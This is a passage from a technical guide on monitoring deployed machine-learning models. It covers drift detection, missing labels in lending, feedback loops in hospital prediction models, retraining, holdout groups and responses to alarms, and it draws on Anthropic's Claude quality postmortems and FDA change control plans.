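| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M can monitor a model without the original training data or further training during monitoring. Detectron needs both, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' records for that purpose. However, D3M is not more sensitive than Detectron overall, and its results are noisy. On the heart data, its detection rate was 25% with 20 cases, lower than with 10, and the rates varied widely between runs.

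Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from later years, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. Its performance did fall when they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, and D3M detected the change.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. If the lender's applicants look the same but default more often, the different versions of its model will agree as much as before. The guarantee also requires the rise in disagreement to be large compared with the shift in the data. If the share of any type of case has changed by up to 10 percentage points and the models' error rate is 5%, disagreement has to rise by at least 30 percentage points.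 The proofs apply to an idealised version of D3M, which the working version only approximates.

### Applicants the lender refuses

Every method that uses labels needs them to represent the cases the team cares about. The lender's labels don't, because it refuses applicants in the high-risk band. In the recession described earlier, the default rate rose by one percentage point among all applicants, but only from 3.1% to 3.3% on granted loans. To have an 80% chance of detecting this smaller rise, the lender would need about 190,000 loans from each period. The low default rate on granted loans limits the lender's losses, but its results would not change at all if the refused applicants had become safe enough to lend to.

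*Hidden Tails* (2026) illustrates how many outcomes can be missing. In its 2012 data from the American platform LendingClub, 53,367 applications led to loans with a known outcome and 337,277 were rejected. Of the loans, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. If we know nothing about whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

Lenders often use "reject inference" to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the main versions, which extrapolate from accepted applicants or give more weight to some of them. These methods depend on accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and a lender that refuses the whole high-risk band has none. The data on the two groups may also not be comparable. For example, LendingClub recorded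 the amount that rejected applicants requested, but the amount on a granted loan may be lower than the request because its credit department reduced it.

### Warnings that change the outcome

When a medical model correctly warns of an event, treatment can prevent that event and leave no label to confirm the warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays high enough, and the record shows a warning followed by no event.

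Suppose a model issues warnings for 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without treatment, 400 of those 1,000 would deteriorate, as would 100 of the other patients. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of the 400 cases. The share of warnings that prove correct then appears to fall from 40% to 20%, and the share of deteriorating patients who had a warning appears to fall from 80% to 67%. If these drops triggered an alarm and the hospital switched off the model, 200 patients would lose the protection it provided.

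Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct warnings differed from its true value by about 65%, although the model was as good as before.

They propose adding back the events that the warnings prevented. In the example, the hospital would estimate that treatment had prevented 200 events among 1,000 warnings, and add 20 points to the observed 20%. It needs to know how many more patients received treatment because of the model and how well the treatment works. The method recovered the true figures in the simulations, but the effect of treatment is hard to estimate from hospital records, since doctors treat the sickest patients first. The hospital has to assume that it has accounted for every such difference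 between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm this. *Prediction Under Interventions* similarly judges predictions against what would have happened if every patient, or none, had received treatment.

A harmful model can look good for the opposite reason. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, even though those tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

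Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, their survival rate falls to 20%. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors, then rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were dying within six months.

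The paper assumes simplified conditions, including a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Under these conditions, a rise in AUROC can accompany either benefit or harm. To tell which, the hospital has to know which patients it treated before and which it treats now. The paper also shows that a model whose probabilities match the results both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not changed those results, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. Hospitals therefore need to monitor deaths and treatments as well as accuracy.

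### Retraining on results the model has shaped

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges applicants more interest if their predicted risk of default is high, which makes them more likely to default. Retraining is the usual response to a fall in accuracy, but in such cases the new data partly reflect the old model's predictions.

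Suppose 9% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, and each point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to the default rate through higher interest. The first model predicts 9%, so the bank raises the interest and 11.25% default. A model retrained on these results predicts 11.25%, and then 11.8% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 12%. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting model performatively stable because further retraining would leave it unchanged. Comparing its predictions with results would show no error, even though the higher interest causes a quarter of the defaults.

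Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes to the model have only small effects on people. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. The stable model may also have a higher loss than another model would have after that other model had affected people.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose a video would get 10 minutes of viewing on its own, and every minute that the platform predicts adds 1.5 minutes because the platform shows the video more prominently. With simple retraining, the prediction goes from 10 to 25 to 47.5 minutes and keeps growing. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions stops this. With a penalty weight of 3, the prediction settles at 10 / (1 + 3 − 1.5), or 4 minutes, and the prediction for a video twice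 as good settles at 8. The videos are then ranked correctly, but the predictions are too low, since people would watch the first video for 16 minutes. A correct ranking may be enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but the lender needs accurate probabilities because it compares them with a cut-off of 9.1%.

In the simplest version of the theory, a team can also measure the feedback from three successive models. The bank's models predicted default rates of 9%, 11.25% and 11.81%. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.25, and the underlying default rate is 11.25% − 0.25 × 9% = 9%. The method fails if a recession or anything else also changes the default rate between models.

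In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used data on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's warnings, with varying diligence and success. They then retrained the model on the altered results. Patients with clear signs of danger had received treatment and survived, so the new model could learn that the signs were harmless. When set to catch 90% of deaths, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly gives no warning.

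One model can also spoil the data for another. A model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% in specificity when researchers built it after a kidney injury model was in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because they depend on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works, and a hospital rarely knows either in advance. No method of updating the models worked well in every case.

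Scotland's health service replaced the third version of its score for the risk of emergency admission with a fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors could already see the third version and may have acted on it, so the data for the fourth version may partly reflect their response.

Retraining looks much better in studies without this feedback. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. A model that was never retrained had an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when retrained every six months and 0.892 when retrained every three. In a similar study of children, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the unchanged model's AUROC fell from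 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its average error in predicting the beds needed each day rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the 2024 figures were 0.838 and 1.8. These studies show that retraining can keep up with outside changes, but they can't show what it does once doctors respond to the model, because nobody acts on the predictions in a replay.

### Random exceptions and holdout groups

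The most direct way to get the missing results is to ignore the model's advice for some randomly chosen people. The lender could approve 5% of the applicants in its high-risk band. Out of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 are in that band, so it would make 100 extra loans and see about 12 defaults. Each of these loans represents 20 applicants, so the estimate for the whole band is 240 defaults.

With the costs used earlier, each such loan loses an average of 0.12 × 4,000 − 0.88 × 400 = 128. The 100 loans would cost 12,800, or about 0.6% of the profit on 10,000 applicants. But 100 loans give only a rough estimate of the band's default rate, 12% plus or minus 6 points. To show reliably that this rate is above the break-even rate of 9.1%, the lender would need about 830 loans, at a cost of about 106,000.

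One lending platform went much further and approved every application for three weeks, although it had previously approved only 44%, according to *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023). This gave the researchers results for the kinds of applicants the platform used to reject. Such experiments harm some borrowers as well as the lender. Of the lender's 830 extra borrowers, about 730 would get a loan they could repay but would otherwise have been refused, while 100 would default.

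In medicine, patients in the random group usually miss out on some benefit. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose a holdout set, a part of the population whose care the risk score does not guide. These patients' outcomes show what would happen without the score, so a team can use them to retrain the model safely. In the hospital example above, a 5% holdout would mean that doctors received no warning about 50 high-risk patients. About 20 of those patients would deteriorate, compared with 10 with warnings.

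A larger holdout gives everyone else a better model but leaves more people without the model's help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show how to find the holdout size with the lowest total cost, and prove that this cost need only grow in proportion to the population to the power of 2/3. A health service with eight times as many patients as another would have four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient. This favours national holdouts over separate ones in each small hospital.

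Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly give them fewer resources. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a hospital violates some ethical principle whether it leaves the model to grow out of date, updates it on distorted data or withholds it from some patients. The paper also argues that holdouts may be the only workable way to update a model if the hospital has not recorded what doctors did in response to the scores.

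Better records could therefore reduce the need for holdouts. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions. A hospital that logs each warning and the treatment that followed can at least try Ansari and colleagues' correction. It could also limit a holdout to patients for whom the benefit of a warning is uncertain, but the results would then apply only to similar patients.

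### Testing the monitor

Before depending on a monitor, a team can test it by replaying past data. The lender would take two years of applications from a period when its model worked well and feed them to the monitor in order. The lender has to reveal each label on the date it originally arrived, and hide the results of loans that the current model would have refused. Otherwise the monitor will seem to detect problems faster than it can in service.

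The lender first replays the data many times without a fault, drawing a new random sample of applicants for each run. It should report the share of two-year runs with at least one alarm. A monthly false alarm rate of 5% produces at least one false alarm in 71% of two-year runs, the figure given at the start of this section. Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms cumulatively and found that the rate stayed below their target throughout. If the true share is 5%, 200 runs will usually include between 4 and 16 with a false alarm, which gives an estimate of 2% to 8%. With 2,000 runs, the estimate will usually be within about 1 percentage point of the true share.

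The lender then plants faults on known dates. It can replace incomes with zeros to imitate a broken data feed. To imitate concept drift, it can relabel one in 98 repaid loans in the low-risk band as a default, which raises that band's default rate from 2% to 3%. The detection delay is the time from the planted fault to the alarm. An average delay can mislead because it leaves out runs without an alarm. If the monitor detects the fault after three months in 70% of runs and misses it in the rest, the lender should report both the three-month delay and the 70% detection rate.

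Testing a monitor on faults of different sizes shows whether it reacts to the harmful ones and ignores the rest. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 20 levels of change in the data, some harmless and some harmful, and repeated each test 250 times. A good monitor raises no alarm while the loss is within the tolerance, and raises alarms more often and sooner as the loss rises further above it.

Extra runs can't add an event, such as a recession, that didn't occur in the original two years of data. The team also plants only the faults it has thought of. The old records don't show how doctors would respond to the new model, so a hospital has to simulate their response, as Vaid and colleagues did, by changing some patients' outcomes after a warning. It should try several assumptions about how often doctors act and how well treatment works, because a monitor that is reliable when doctors ignore the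 model may raise false alarms when they follow it.

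## Responding to an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the team knows that a metric has crossed a threshold but usually not why. It then has to confirm that the alarm is real, limit the harm, find the cause, choose a remedy and check that the remedy worked. The team should not wait for a full diagnosis before limiting the harm. OpenAI, for example, edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the rollback. In Naveed and colleagues' survey of 91 practitioners, 16% said that finding and fixing a fault took less than a day, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days to more than a week.

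### Confirming the signal

The team first checks that the monitor is working and that the figure that triggered the alarm is based on enough cases. These checks resolve many alarms. Suppose a harmful fault begins on one day in 100, and a lender's monitor detects it the same day 80% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, the monitor would raise 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms would be true.

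Engineers who keep investigating false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, found that engineers who got too many false alerts silenced them and so risked missing real declines. Small samples are one cause of false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the population stability index often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

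Requiring several signals to agree can reduce false alarms. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One team acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. If the lender required two independent monitors like the one above to agree, 72% of its alarms would be true, but it would detect only 64% of faults on the first day. Monitors that read the same data are rarely independent, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The lender could call someone out only when both monitors raise an alarm, and have a person review alarms from just one monitor once a day.

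### Limiting the harm

Until the lender knows the cause of an alarm, how far it goes in responding should depend on how likely the alarm is to be true. A loan in its medium-risk band earns an average of 0.95 × 400 − 0.05 × 4,000 = 180. If the band's default rate has risen to 15%, each loan loses an average of 260. Pausing approvals in that band therefore saves money on average only if the chance of a true alarm is above 180/440, or 41%. The lender should pause when both monitors agree, but not on the single monitor's alarm. A milder measure, such as sending those applications to loan officers, makes sense at a lower probability because responding to a false alarm then takes only some staff time.

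### Finding the cause

The fault may lie in the data feed, the software around the model, the model itself, the outside world or the way people use the system. One quick test is to rerun inputs saved before the alarm through the system. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same input, answers that differ from the logged ones mean that the software or the model has changed. If the answers match, the team should look at the incoming data, the outside world and how people use the system.

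Checking which groups are affected can also help identify the cause. A national holiday changes sales in one country, whereas a broken component often affects every group. In one case that Leest and colleagues describe, an outage in a service that supplied the model had shifted predictions in every customer group, though in different ways.

The data feed is a good place to start, since data faults were the main kind of failure in six of the seven focus groups. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data. Another saw the number of predictions fall and found that one input was arriving empty.

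Divided ownership makes such faults harder to trace. Data engineers usually check the source tables, machine learning engineers watch the predictions, and business staff often set the rules that turn scores into decisions. One participant estimated that there were about 100 times as many rules as models. Another described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data entered the system. Participants in five of the seven groups had no systematic map of how data moved through their systems. A team that had one quickly found the filter that had shrunk its sample.

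Teams often keep records of changes that do not help them diagnose a fault. One participant said that their team tracked versions but did not automatically match a change of settings to the sharp shift in data that followed. The focus groups were too few to show how common these problems are. The lender can avoid some of the delay by putting one named person in charge of each response, whichever team is responsible for the fault.

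### Choosing a remedy

If a data feed or a piece of software is broken, the team should repair it. The other remedies either protect people until the repair is ready or address problems that a repair cannot fix.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The fault began with a new version | It cannot reverse a change in the world |
| Threshold change | The estimates are right, but costs or capacity have changed | It can hide a fault in the estimates |
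| Recalibration | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | It cannot correct a wrong ranking |
| Retraining | The ranking is wrong, and enough labelled cases reflect the new conditions | It is slower and can build the fault into the model |
| Restricted use | The fault affects one group or task, or nobody knows the cause yet | Some people lose the service or wait for a person |
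| Retirement | The model has the wrong target, or no version is good enough | The organisation needs another way to decide |

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the fastest remedy, and the team already knows how that version behaves. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), another interview study, found that engineers looked for quick ways to restore service because reacting to a model fault often took so long. But if borrowers have started to default more often, the lender's earlier version is unlikely to do better, because it learned from even older loans. A rollback also removes any fixes that came with the newer version.

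Changing the threshold is appropriate when the decision rule is out of date. Some teams in the focus groups had improved a model but kept old thresholds that no longer suited the new scores. However, a new threshold can make the total look normal without fixing the problem. If missing incomes push good applicants into the high-risk band, a higher threshold restores the approval rate partly by approving people who really are high-risk.

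Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities but keeps their ranking. Suppose the default rates in the lender's low- and medium-risk bands rise from 2% and 5% to 3% and 6%, so that the overall rate among its borrowers rises from 3.1% to 4.1%. Multiplying the predicted odds of default by 1.34 makes the average estimate match the new overall rate. The low-risk estimate becomes 2.7%, which is still slightly too low, and the medium-risk estimate becomes 6.6%, which is now too high. Both stay below the 9.1% cut-off, so no decision changes. The lender needs far fewer labels to estimate this multiplier than to train a new model, but the labels still have to be recent.

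Restricting a model's use keeps it working where it is still reliable. For example, a hospital could stop using an X-ray model on images from one new scanner. Retiring a model is the right choice when better data would not help, as when it predicts the cost of care but the hospital needs to know who is ill.

### When retraining makes matters worse

A model retrained on faulty data learns patterns that the fault created. Suppose 10% of a music service's subscribers have stopped listening, and 40% of them will leave within a month, compared with 5% of the others. A software fault then records zero listening for half of the active subscribers. Only 11% of all subscribers with a recorded zero leave, so a model retrained on that month's data estimates an 11% risk for them. Once engineers repair the fault, that estimate is far too low, because the subscribers with a recorded zero are again those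 who have stopped listening, and 40% of them leave.

Retraining can also fail because labels arrive late. If the lender's applicants began to default more often last month, its labelled loans don't yet reflect the change, so a retrained model will still learn the old relationship between income and default. A model retrained on a short, unusual period may instead fit conditions that have ended by the time it goes live. Where doctors act on a model's warnings, retraining on new data can teach it that danger signs are harmless, as the simulations of intensive care showed.

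Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, the intervals ranged from an hour to a few months, and no participant reported a scientific method for choosing them. One engineer's model took three to four hours to train, so the team started each run as soon as the last one finished. Scheduled retraining lets a model follow gradual changes without waiting for an alarm, and it worked well in the replayed emergency department records. However, a model that retrains every hour may train on data from a broken feed before anyone has read the alarm. It is safer to suspend scheduled training automatically whenever a data check fails, and to send each retrained model through the release gate.

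### Checking that the fix worked

The team should rerun the cases that failed, then watch live results before lifting any restrictions. Suppose a chatbot's error rate jumped from 10% to 25%. If people check 100 new answers after a fix and find 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. This rules out 25%, but the error rate could still be 13% rather than 10%. Some fixes also take longer to check than others. If a lender repairs its income feed and recalibrates its model, it can confirm within a day that incomes are arriving again, but it has to wait a year to confirm that the model estimates defaults correctly.

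### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults overlapped in August and September 2025, and how every step after the first complaints was difficult. The company runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and offers them directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| Fault | Start | Remedy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
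| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and errors in output | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| Errors in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | Rollbacks from 4 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given |

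The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user. The peak share was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. By 16 September, Anthropic had corrected the routing on its own platforms and Google's, but the fix was still spreading through Amazon's when the company published its account.

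The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and some received code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Its engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic rolled back Haiku 3.5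 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It also rolled back Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The share of requests affected also helps explain why. Suppose misrouting cut accuracy on the affected requests from 90% to 40%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would fall only to 89.6%, and a test would need about 90,000 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% were affected, overall accuracy would fall to 82%, and about 290 cases per version would be enough. Even then, the test could detect the drop only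 if its requests went through the same routing as users' requests.

Users were the first to notice problems, but their reports in early August looked like normal variation. Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late that month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected users but slowed the search. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine change.

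Anthropic afterwards developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later the company had a similar problem with different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the service through which other companies use the models directly. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic any of the changes affected.

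On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had found only slightly lower quality at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

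On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

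The last change went live on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. To shorten answers, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of the added tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company does not say how many cases that test contained. A single 3% drop among many tests could be chance, but this is less likely because both models dropped.

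Anthropic said it would have more staff use the exact version the public gets, and would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence would get a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release. Anthropic also improved its automated code review. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the March bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

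### Why overlapping faults are hard to diagnose

When several faults overlap, complaints may continue after a successful fix. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, two models ran at reduced reasoning effort and also had a bug that made them forgetful. Restoring the higher reasoning effort on 7 April could not stop complaints about forgetfulness, because the bug lasted three more days. A team that judged the fix by total complaints might have concluded that the fix had failed.

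Overlapping faults also make the pattern harder to see. In both episodes, the faults affected different users at different times, so the reports together looked like random variation. Staff who try to reproduce a complaint may be using a model, server or setting that the fault does not affect.

Sorting complaints by the server, model version and settings that produced each answer can make a small fault visible. Suppose a service normally receives about 400 complaints a day, give or take 40, and a fault on servers that handle 0.8% of requests adds 20. The total of 420 is within the normal range, but complaints about those servers' answers rise from about three to 23. A company can make this comparison without reading any conversations if it logs these details for every answer.

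Releasing changes one at a time would also help, though it would slow improvement. Testing each change alone would not be enough, since Anthropic found that the instruction on length caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line from the complete prompt, as its engineers did, tests that line together with the rest of the prompt.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have less freedom to change a model quickly. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) notes that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get planned changes authorised with the original device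 and later make them without a new submission.

The agency set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has the same three parts in both versions, and the details below come from the 2024 version.

The description of modifications lists each specific change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether it applies to every device or only those at some sites. FDA recommends including only a small number of changes that the manufacturer can test.

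The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails these criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original prevents slow decline, because if every update could be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points.

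The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, which Anthropic's prompt tests did not adequately assess.

In one of FDA's invented examples, software warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms and release the new version if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability. In another example, a skin-lesion program may run on new phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but the plan doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients. In a further example, the manufacturer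 needs a new submission even though the plan covers the change, because it has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in the protocol.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. A plan also does not guarantee that a bad update can be reversed. The 2024 text includes rollback only as a question for manufacturers to consider, while Carvalho and colleagues advise manufacturers to define rollback criteria in advance.

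*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, followed a plan when retraining it. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also checked that results for subgroups were not materially worse than before, and made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training and test sets.

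Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans. Carvalho and colleagues found plans for 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, or 1.5%. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, found them for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the first count includes devices authorised before 2023 and stops a year earlier.

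It is unclear why the numbers are low. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, and attributed the low use to "unidentified barriers". Some possible reasons lie in the rules. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar on the final guidance, and a manufacturer has to predict its changes and the tests for them before the device is on the market. Departing from an authorised plan can also lead to legal action. No study has yet tested whether these rules deter manufacturers.

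Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital that reads only the summary cannot tell whether anyone is monitoring the model or what would lead the manufacturer to update it.

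## What to record, and what the rules require

After an alarm, a team can rerun old inputs only if it saved them, and can match a shift in the data to a settings change only if someone recorded when the change happened. Most such facts take little effort to record at the time but are hard to reconstruct later. The lender needs six records.

| Record | Who writes it | When it changes | Later question it answers |
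|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Software, automatically | With every application | What did the system do in this case? |
| Model inventory | A central risk team, from details that model owners confirm | When a model enters development, goes live or retires | Which other models does this fault affect? |
| Model card or system card | The developers, with a reviewer from outside the team | With every new version | Was this use within the system's limits? |
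| Risk register | The owner of each risk | Every quarter and after any incident | Did anyone foresee this, and what did they do about it? |
| Approval record | The person who approves or holds the version | At each release gate, with no later edits | What did the approver know at the time? |
| Postmortem | The person who led the response | Until the team finishes the last repair | Why did it happen, and could it happen again? |

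### What goes into each record

The event log needs one entry per application, with the time, a case number, the model version, the inputs, the estimated probability of default, the cut-off in force, the decision and any change a loan officer made. The inputs have to be the values the model received, because looking them up later may give different values. For example, if a broken feed gave an applicant's income as zero and the model refused the loan, a lookup after engineers repaired the feed would show the correct income instead of the zero that led to the refusal.

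The lender should also log the date each repayment result arrived, so that it can replay the data accurately when it tests a monitor. If it approves 5% of high-risk applicants at random, it has to mark those loans in the log and record the 5% probability, so that analysts can weight them correctly. A chatbot's log must also cover the software around the model, including the system prompt, the settings and the server, because a log of model versions alone would not have located Anthropic's 2025 routing fault.

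A model inventory lists every model an organisation is developing or using, with its purpose, owner, version, supplier, data sources and monitors. It also lists the other models and rules that use each model's output. If the lender's income feed fails, staff should be able to use the inventory to find within minutes that the same feed supplies the model that sets credit limits. Retired models belong in the inventory too, because the labels for the last loans they approved take another year to arrive.

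Most readers of a model card, such as loan officers, approvers and auditors, did not build the model. The entry below connects one of the model's limits to a monitor and to a person who has to act.

| Field | Model card entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Default model, version 4 |
| Intended use | Estimating the probability that an applicant for a personal loan defaults within a year |
| Not for | Setting interest rates, because a higher rate would itself make default more likely |
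| Test results | Default rates of 2% in the low-risk band, 5% in the medium-risk band and 12% in the high-risk band |
| Known limit | The 12% comes from 100 randomly approved loans, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18% |
| Monitor | Share of applicants in the high-risk band, every month |
| Threshold | 25% (normal share: 20%) |
| Owner and action | The head of credit reviews a sample of decisions within two days and can suspend automatic decisions |

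A system card would add the cut-off, the business rules and the instructions to loan officers, because a refusal depends on these as much as on the model. A card that described only the models would have left out all three 2026 changes to Claude Code.

A risk register lists what could still go wrong. This row covers a kind of concept drift that the lender's drift monitors cannot detect.

| Field | Risk register entry |
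|---|---|
| Risk | The medium-risk band's default rate rises from 5% to 15% while applications look the same |
| Likelihood | 5% a year (the credit team's judgement; range 2% to 10%) |
| Loss without the monitor | About 1 million |
| Monitor | Share of the band's borrowers who miss their first payment (normally 3%) |
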